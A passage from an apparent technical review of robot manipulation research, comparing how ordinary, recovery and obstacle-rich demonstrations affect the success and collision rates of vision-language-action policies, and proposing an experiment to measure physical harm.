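| 25 | 11 | 62 | 28 | 15 |
| 50 | 18 | 31 | 27 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 37 | 16 | 30 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 35 | 7.8 | 29 | 1.9 |

In recordings of the runs, ACT trained on 12 demonstrations usually closed the gripper in the wrong place. With 25 and 50 demonstrations it mostly reached the ball but often lost it, and with 100 or more it rarely made either error. Both are errors of precision in movements that every demonstration contains, at positions within the area that the demonstrations covered. When errors are of this kind, ordinary demonstrations can be enough for a high success rate. The table-leg policies that Zeng and colleagues trained on 1,000 scripted demonstrations are another example.

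π0.5 did better than ACT with little data but hardly improved after 25 demonstrations. Cowling warns against concluding that more data had stopped helping. The number of training steps was the same for every dataset, so the policy with 200 demonstrations saw each recorded moment only about twice, compared with 31 times for the policy with 12. Longer training might have raised the later results.

### Too little training on the largest datasets

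The same problem may affect the picking study. Each of its demonstrations contains 50 steps, so 100,000 of them contain 5 million steps. The default training run draws 30,000 batches of 128 examples, or 3.84 million examples. If the largest run used this default, it did not get through all its data once, while the run with 10,000 demonstrations went through its data almost eight times. A flat result under these conditions may reflect the length of training more than the value of the data.

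Liu and colleagues also kept the number of training steps fixed, so training length can't easily explain why the altered data did so much better. Longer training on 1,000 ordinary demonstrations might have improved success by more than 6 points per doubling. But it would probably not have stopped the empty lifts, since demonstrations that always lift give the policy no reason to check the gripper first.

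The training method can matter more than the data or the number of steps. Cowling first fine-tuned π0.5 with a method that changes only 0.07% of the model's weights, and the robot succeeded in 4 of 110 runs. After a larger part of the model was trained on the same recordings, it succeeded in 130 of 200. A result of 0%, such as the one for peg insertion, can therefore come from an unsuitable training method. That explanation is less likely for peg insertion, because the human corrections started from the same fine-tuned model and succeeded.

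Small numbers of trials add to the uncertainty. When Cowling tested a policy twice on the same ten layouts, the two scores differed by two successes on average, and the outcome changed on a third of the layouts. The baselines may also be biased, because Liu, Jiang, Chen and their colleagues each propose an alternative to ordinary demonstrations and so had less reason to find the best training settings for ordinary ones. Cowling, and Emukpere and colleagues, had no competing method to promote.

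### Adding recoveries instead

*RePO-VLA* adds recordings of recovery rather than more ordinary demonstrations. In these recordings, an operator brings the robot into a bad state and then demonstrates the way out. Each real task starts with 200 ordinary demonstrations and 50 recovery recordings. For two tasks, pouring water and folding a towel, the researchers doubled and then quadrupled the recovery recordings. In the hardest tests, a person disturbed each run once, for example by moving an object or making it slip.

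Under these disturbances, success rose from 30% with the original recovery data to 65% with twice as much and 75% with four times as much. The model trained only on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 20% of runs. With only 10 runs per task, the rise from 30% to 75% could be anywhere from roughly 17 to 73 percentage points, so its size is uncertain, but it is hard to attribute to chance. Success without disturbances also rose, from 40% to 80%.

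The benefit of recovery data also depends on how it is labeled. In training, each recorded moment has a label between 0 and 1, with 1 for successful actions and recoveries and 0 for the mistakes that made a recovery necessary. When the robot works by itself, the label is always 1, much like the positive label in RECAP. On the towel task under disturbances, the policy trained on the largest dataset without these labels succeeded 20% of the time, no better than with ordinary demonstrations. With labels, the same dataset gave 70% success. Without them, the policy probably copied the mistakes along with the recoveries.

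The experiment also did not include a policy trained on 150 more ordinary demonstrations instead of 150 more recoveries, and that comparison would settle the question. The peg-insertion results suggest that such a policy might gain little, but they come from a different robot and task.

### What a success rate says about harm

In all these experiments, adding ordinary demonstrations mainly improved movements that the demonstrations already contained. No experiment showed a policy acquiring a response that was missing from its data just because the dataset grew. These results are consistent with the case against relying on more demonstrations of the same kind, but they did not directly test how policies handle hazards, because the main measure was nearly always task success.

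A higher success rate can reduce harm. In Cowling's main comparison, ACT failed in only 8 of 80 runs with 100 and 200 demonstrations, so collisions caused at most 8 failures. Across all policies and datasets, Cowling counted 127 such failures in 1,340 runs. The arm knocked the felt ball out of play in 79 of them and hit the basket, the table or a camera in the other 48. However, a successful run can also include a collision, because a run counts as a success whenever the ball ends up in the basket.

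The empty-lift probe is more relevant to hazards because it tests what a policy does after something has gone wrong. Lifting an empty gripper is harmless, but a policy that doesn't check its grip may also lift a mug by the very edge of its handle and drop it from a height. More ordinary demonstrations would still raise that policy's success rate in Liu and colleagues' main test, because better aim would make bad grips rarer.

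A policy that breaks something in 1 of every 1,000 runs would rarely do so in a test of 50 runs, so two policies could have the same measured success rate even if one breaks things ten times as often as the other.

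## Whether any of this data covers collisions, dropped loads and people

Ordinary test runs miss rare hazards, so some benchmark designers put one into every run, such as an obstacle in the robot's path, a gripper that opens at the wrong moment, or a person who walks up to the table. They have done this most thoroughly for collisions, less for dropped loads, and only recently for people.

### Collision-free demonstrations near obstacles

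The LIBERO-Safety demonstrations, which Cui and colleagues released in June 2026, contain no collisions but show a simulated robot working close to things it could hit. This makes them the most direct test of whether a policy learns to avoid a hazard from safe demonstrations near it. For each task, a person specified a few key poses, such as the one just before the grasp. A motion planner then used the position of every object to connect these poses. It generated 500 candidate demonstrations for each of 40 tasks, and 19,664 of the 20,000 passed human screening.

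The tasks form four suites:

- *Grasping*: take hold of an object by a suitable part.
- *Interaction*: work alongside a simulated person.
- *Clutter*: move around obstacles on the table.
- *Hands*: move around a human hand that holds an object in mid-air.

Each suite has three levels with five tasks each. Level 0 is the plain version. At level 1, objects or people change position, and the obstacles and hands keep moving during the run. Cui and colleagues withheld level 2 from training. It introduces unfamiliar object orientations in the grasping suite, unfamiliar obstacles in the clutter suite and unfamiliar hand poses in the hands suite. In the interaction suite, only the wording of the instructions changes.

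They fine-tuned eight VLAs on the demonstrations and ran each task 10 times for each of three training seeds. A run ends in failure if the robot touches an obstacle or breaks any other safety constraint. Each cell gives the percentage success rates at levels 0, 1 and 2.

| Model | Grasping | Interaction | Clutter | Hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 6 / 8 / 4 | 4 / 22 / 1 | 13 / 3 / 13 | 0 / 21 / 0 |
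| OpenVLA-OFT | 50 / 79 / 1 | 68 / 80 / 69 | 65 / 41 / 40 | 61 / 51 / 43 |
| π0 | 35 / 38 / 11 | 26 / 30 / 21 | 1 / 11 / 1 | 3 / 5 / 1 |
| π0.5 | 79 / 59 / 35 | 85 / 89 / 83 | 58 / 63 / 57 | 55 / 59 / 51 |
| UniVLA | 37 / 21 / 11 | 47 / 44 / 22 | 39 / 33 / 35 | 18 / 30 / 19 |
| VLA-JEPA | 61 / 44 / 17 | 81 / 83 / 59 | 53 / 48 / 49 | 45 / 53 / 47 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57 / 44 / 13 | 69 / 81 / 68 | 53 / 46 / 48 | 51 / 52 / 49 |
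| GR00T N1.6 | 65 / 51 / 19 | 75 / 85 / 73 | 55 / 49 / 53 | 51 / 55 / 50 |

Most of the stronger models handled unfamiliar obstacles and hand poses almost as well as familiar ones. Unfamiliar orientations caused much more trouble in grasping, where π0.5 fell from 79% at level 0 to 35% at level 2. Each level has its own tasks, so comparisons between levels are rough.

The collision rates are more informative about safety. Cui and colleagues also tested two of the models without fine-tuning on the team's data, and after fine-tuning on demonstrations without obstacles.

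| Training | π0.5, runs with a collision | OpenVLA-OFT, runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| Demonstrations without obstacles | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| 50 demonstrations per task near obstacles | 12.7% | 20.0% |
| 500 demonstrations per task near obstacles | 10.0% | 11.7% |

The lower two figures for π0.5 come from level 2 of the hands suite. The paper doesn't specify which tasks the upper two rows cover, so the comparison is approximate. But a difference in tasks probably doesn't explain a fall this large, from about 60% to between 10% and 20%. Demonstrations that pass near obstacles without touching them seem to teach avoidance, and 50 demonstrations per task produced most of the effect.

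Using ten times as many demonstrations of this kind brought a smaller gain. The further fall of 2.7 percentage points for π0.5 could be chance, even with 300 runs per figure, twice as many as the standard protocol provides. The 8.3-point fall for OpenVLA-OFT is less likely to be chance.

Cui and colleagues conclude that highly varied training leads to safer trajectories. However, their sets of 50 and 500 demonstrations come from the same randomised generator, so the comparison doesn't separate variety from quantity. They would have needed a set of 500 demonstrations with little variation to do that. They also removed the obstacles from the clutter suite, and π0.5 then moved straight to its target instead of repeating the detours it had learned. This suggests that the policy's detours depended on the obstacles, but they illustrate the behaviour without reporting how often it occurred.

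A robot can also have a low collision rate because it gets little done. At level 2 of the hands suite, π0.5 succeeded in 51% of runs and collided in 10%, so about 39% failed without a collision. Cui and colleagues describe robots that halted, swung back and forth until time ran out, or grasped the wrong object. The planner, which had exact positions, succeeded in 87% of runs without any collisions, so most of the tasks had a safe solution.

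The clutter suite had lower collision rates. At level 0, π0.5 collided in 2.7% of runs. The rate stayed between 2.0% and 4.7% when the researchers changed the camera view, the background, the robot's starting pose or the objects, or added image noise. It rose to 6.3% when they rearranged the layout.

None of the demonstrations shows what to do after contact, and each test run ends at the first violation. The results therefore cover avoiding an obstacle but not limiting the damage after hitting it.

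### Collision rates without such demonstrations

SafeLIBERO, a benchmark introduced with *VLSA*, adds obstacles to the standard simulated tasks of an older benchmark, LIBERO. In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested a version of π0.5 tuned on the standard tasks, and it collided in 76.9% of 1,600 runs.

They then added a filter based on a control barrier function that covered the whole arm and any object in the gripper. The collision rate fell to 8.8%, and the share of runs that succeeded without a collision rose from 18.3% to 52.1%. When the filter left out the held object, the collision rate was 23.3%. A robot can keep its gripper clear of a glass and still knock the glass over with a long object it is carrying. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute some of the remaining collisions to obstacles the sensors didn't detect and to objects that slipped within the gripper, which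 changed the shape the filter had to protect.

When obstacles move, the filter's information goes out of date. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added an obstacle that crosses part of the scene in 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared a filter that received the obstacle's exact position once, at the start, with one that tracked all objects at every step. The second filter used the policy's internal attention to identify the object the robot was reaching for and treated everything else as an obstacle. The table shows π0.5's collision rates, averaged over four task suites.

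| Obstacle | No filter | Position fixed at the start | Positions updated at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target object | 88% | 18% | 24% |
| Still, in the robot's path | 77% | 24% | 31% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

When the obstacle moved, the filter that used its old position was almost useless. Updating the positions raised the share of safe successes from 26% to 56%. But the obstacle moved more slowly than the arm could, by design, and both filters protected only the gripper. A faster hand, or one reaching for the robot's elbow, would be a harder test.

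The 8.8% for a filter on SafeLIBERO and the 10% for obstacle demonstrations on LIBERO-Safety come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the two methods. InteR-VLA combined both methods on the same robot, where avoidance demonstrations without a filter still left many collisions.

### Harm inside successful runs

Harmful contact also occurs in ordinary tasks without added obstacles. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replayed simulated runs and checked them against physical limits, including 200 newtons of contact force, 5 millimetres of movement for a bystander object, and 15 degrees of tilt for a held object. Fifteen policies had success rates above 90% on LIBERO, yet 18% to 28% of their runs broke at least one limit. On kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of *successful* runs broke at least one.

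Some of these violations, such as pushing a salt shaker 6 millimetres, harm nobody. But the result shows that a success rate can't replace a measure of harm. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, found the same for robots that follow instructions to navigate buildings. Depending on the system, the robot touched a wall or furniture in 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs. These runs took place in a simulator that let the robot slide along whatever it hit.

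### Missed grasps and dropped loads

The best evidence on failed manipulation from real robots covers missed and unstable grasps. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) trained four policies for a cheap tabletop arm with 100 demonstrations per task. They ran each policy 20 times on each of four tasks, for a total of 320 runs, and counted how often the policies recovered from errors without help.

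π0.5 recovered from 8 of 26 failures, Wall-X from 8 of 39, ACT from 2 of 31 and SmolVLA from 1 of 31. With so few cases, π0.5's true recovery rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 50%. Still, π0.5 and Wall-X together did clearly better than the other two. All four learned from the same demonstrations, so the difference must have another source. Broad pretraining probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because SmolVLA is also a pretrained VLA and recovered least often.

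Of the 16 recoveries by π0.5 and Wall-X, 11 came in a task where the robot packs snacks into a box. When the gripper misses a snack, the snack usually stays where it was, so the robot is back in a state that ordinary demonstrations cover and can try again. In a colour-sorting task, the four policies recovered from only 1 of 39 failures. After a mug falls on its side, by contrast with a missed snack, the scene no longer resembles the start of any demonstration.

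In 98% of its failed runs, ACT at some point acted as if the task were in a different state from its actual one, for example by carrying on with the transport after a failed grasp. π0.5 did so in 46% of its failed runs. Lifting an empty gripper in the PerturBot experiment is the same kind of error.

These failures were not induced, so each policy faced a different set, and a weak policy may have faced worse ones. Inducing the failure makes the comparison fairer. The simulated test in *RePO-VLA* holds the gripper open for about a second as the grasp begins. Training with recoveries helped most on tasks where the robot then had to grasp or align the object again. *IMBench* (2026) includes a task in which the gripper opens once while carrying an object, and the robot has to pick the object up again. In another task, a push topples a stack of cubes. *RoboRecover* (2026) collects states in which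 earlier runs had gone off course and starts several policies from the same states.

All these tests measure whether the robot can finish the task afterwards. That makes sense for a cube, which survives the fall, but not for a glass, which the robot has to grip more tightly or lower before it falls. Fan and colleagues come closer to measuring whether the robot prevents a fall, by counting a downward slip of 2 centimetres in the gripper as a violation even if the object never falls.

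### Simulated hands and people

In LIBERO-Safety's hands suite, π0.5 succeeded in 59% of runs when the hand was moving, which was no worse than with a still hand. Demonstrations around moving hands can therefore produce a policy that succeeds around them fairly often. But at level 2 the robot hit the hand or the object it held in 10% of runs, which would be unacceptable with a real hand.

The simulated hands also move along fixed lines or circles and don't react to the robot. The interaction suite has the highest success rates in the benchmark, but its withheld level changes only the wording of the instructions. π0.5's 83% there is evidence that it understands paraphrases, but not that it can handle a person who behaves in unfamiliar ways. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated people lack the unpredictability of real ones.

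*Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) adds an animated person to 168 simulated kitchen scenes. The robot's progress triggers the person's actions, such as mopping the floor in the robot's way, closing a fridge the robot has just opened, or moving the plate it is about to pick up. Any contact with the person counts as failure. The strongest of four policies succeeded in 61.9% of scenes without the person and 20.8% with the person, and it touched the person in roughly half of all runs. The other three policies' success rates also fell by more than half.

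### Judging contact from images

Some monitoring systems use a vision-language model, like the one inside a VLA, to decide when the robot should stop, so it matters how well these models judge contact. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) introduces TouchSafeBench, a benchmark built from 2,940 simulated episodes in which a mobile robot shares a home with a person. Each question shows three moments from an episode, and the model has to decide whether the robot is safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person.

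The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. The F1 score for each answer combines the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its predictions that are correct. Random guessing scores about 33%. The best result was 56%, from GPT-5.5 with all camera views, while a human expert scored 74% on a sample of the same clips. The best model scored 51% and the expert 75% on warning of a collision up to a second ahead.

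GPT-5.5 with all camera views gave false alarms in 74% of cases where the robot came close to a person without touching anything, compared with 22% for the expert. A robot that stopped at every such warning would get little work done. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model with extra robotics training, gave fewer false alarms but was no better overall.

Averaged over models and types of input, the models identified 39% of collisions with people but only 21% of collisions with the surroundings, such as furniture and walls. Wang and colleagues found that the models often described the wall or doorway correctly but failed to connect it with the position of the robot's body. GPT-5.5 also scored only 52% on two-choice questions about recordings of a real robot among walking people.

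Newer models have replaced those tested and may do better. The tested models also received no measurements of the robot's own position, which a real monitor would have. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a VLA can judge the distance between its arm and a hand just because its pretrained part can recognise both.

### A person beside a real robot

Only a few small tests have had a person enter the workspace during a real run. In the clearest one, from Chen and colleagues' *Tripwire*, a robot had to hang up a mug or a towel while a person either blocked the arm or moved the target object. The robot's learned policy alone succeeded in 1 of 40 trials. It succeeded in 5 of 40 when a general-purpose model supervised it but regained control only at the end of each stretch of movement.

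Their own system succeeded in 25 of 40. The supervising model writes a short program that runs alongside the policy, uses a small vision-language model to locate the person, and combines the result with depth measurements. If the person comes too close, the program stops the robot before the supervising model starts deciding what to do next. On average, a check takes 0.24 seconds and a decision by the supervising model takes 4.3 seconds. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second would travel 12 centimetres during a check and more than 2 metres during a decision.

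These success rates don't show how often the robot touched the person. The trials also compare ways of supervising a policy, not ways of training it.

Wilkinson and colleagues trained a real robot on 430 obstacle-free demonstrations of putting a banana into a bowl. In one continuous trial with their filter, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace. The robot kept its safety margin throughout and placed the banana twice. They report no comparable trial without the filter, so the result shows that the system can work, but not how much the filter reduced the risk. The evidence for Römer and colleagues' braking filter is stronger, but there too the protection came from the filter. None of these three projects varied the demonstrations to test whether a policy can learn to stop for a person.

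### An experiment that would decide

To settle the disagreement about data, researchers would have to give each approach the same resources and then measure harm. They could start with one real robot and one policy trained on 200 ordinary demonstrations of carrying a mug past a glass. Four teams would then get 10 hours each to add data:

- *Same kind*: more demonstrations recorded in the same way.
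- *Varied*: demonstrations with other mugs, loads, paths and clutter, but no staged hazards.
- *Corrective*: takeovers while the policy runs.
- *Staged*: responses to a slipping mug, a gripper almost touching the glass, and a dummy hand entering the workspace.

The 10 hours should include setting up, watching the robot and resetting the scene. Counting only recorded minutes would favour corrections, because it leaves out the time a supervisor spends watching successful runs. Each team should also be free to tune its training settings, and train several policies, so that one lucky or unlucky run doesn't decide the result.

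The tests would start every policy from the same hazardous states, as RoboRecover does with runs that have gone off course. To test collisions, the gripper would start 20, 10 or 5 millimetres from the glass, already moving toward it. To test drops, the gripper would loosen briefly during transport. To test contact with people, a motor would push a dummy hand into the arm's path at different speeds and at different moments within an action chunk. The hands and directions of approach should differ from those in the staged recordings, so that policies trained on those recordings are not tested on cases they have already seen.

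Starting runs in hazardous states makes the experiment practical. Detecting a fall in the rate of harm from 20% to 10% with 80% power takes about 200 runs per group. For four groups and three hazards, that is 2,400 runs, or 40 hours at one minute each. If a hazard arose naturally only once in 1,000 runs, each group would need about 200,000 runs to encounter it 200 times.

The researchers would also need runs from ordinary starting positions, because the total risk depends on how often a policy gets into trouble. For rare hazards, it is approximately

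$$P(\text{harm}) \approx \sum_k p_k h_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that a run enters hazardous state $k$, and $h_k$ is the probability of harm from there. Suppose the original policy comes dangerously close to the glass in 10% of runs and hits it in 80% of those cases. If corrections reduce the first figure to 1%, the robot hits the glass in 0.8% of runs. If staged data reduce the second figure to 8%, the result is the same. A test that only starts beside the glass would miss the benefit of corrections entirely. For the reaching hand, training can't change $p_k$, so only $h_k$ matters.

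The main outcomes should be physical measurements. A force sensor in the glass and the dummy hand would record peak contact force. Cameras would record how far the mug slips, whether it falls and from what height. For the hand, the researchers would measure the smallest distance to the robot and the stopping distance

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the arm's speed, $t$ the time before it starts to brake and $a$ its deceleration. At 0.5 metres per second, with a delay of 0.35 seconds and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the arm travels about 24 centimetres. Of these, 17.5 come from the delay, which better demonstrations may not shorten if the policy executes long chunks. Separation is also practical to measure with real people. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) recorded an average minimum of 21.8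 centimetres between a robot and the hands of its participants, although a hand-designed controller moved that robot.

If broad demonstrations are enough, the varied group should do about as well as the staged group even with the hand, which it has never seen. If turning back early is enough, the corrective group should have the lowest rate of harm from ordinary starts, even if it does badly from 5 millimetres. If policies need examples of the hazard itself, the staged group should brake sooner for the hand and drop fewer mugs.

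Repeating all the tests with the same safety filter would double the work to about 80 hours. If the filter makes contact equally rare in all four groups, the choice of data would mainly affect whether the robot finishes the task. The groups would still differ in how often they drop mugs, because a filter that only keeps the arm away from things doesn't tighten the grip.
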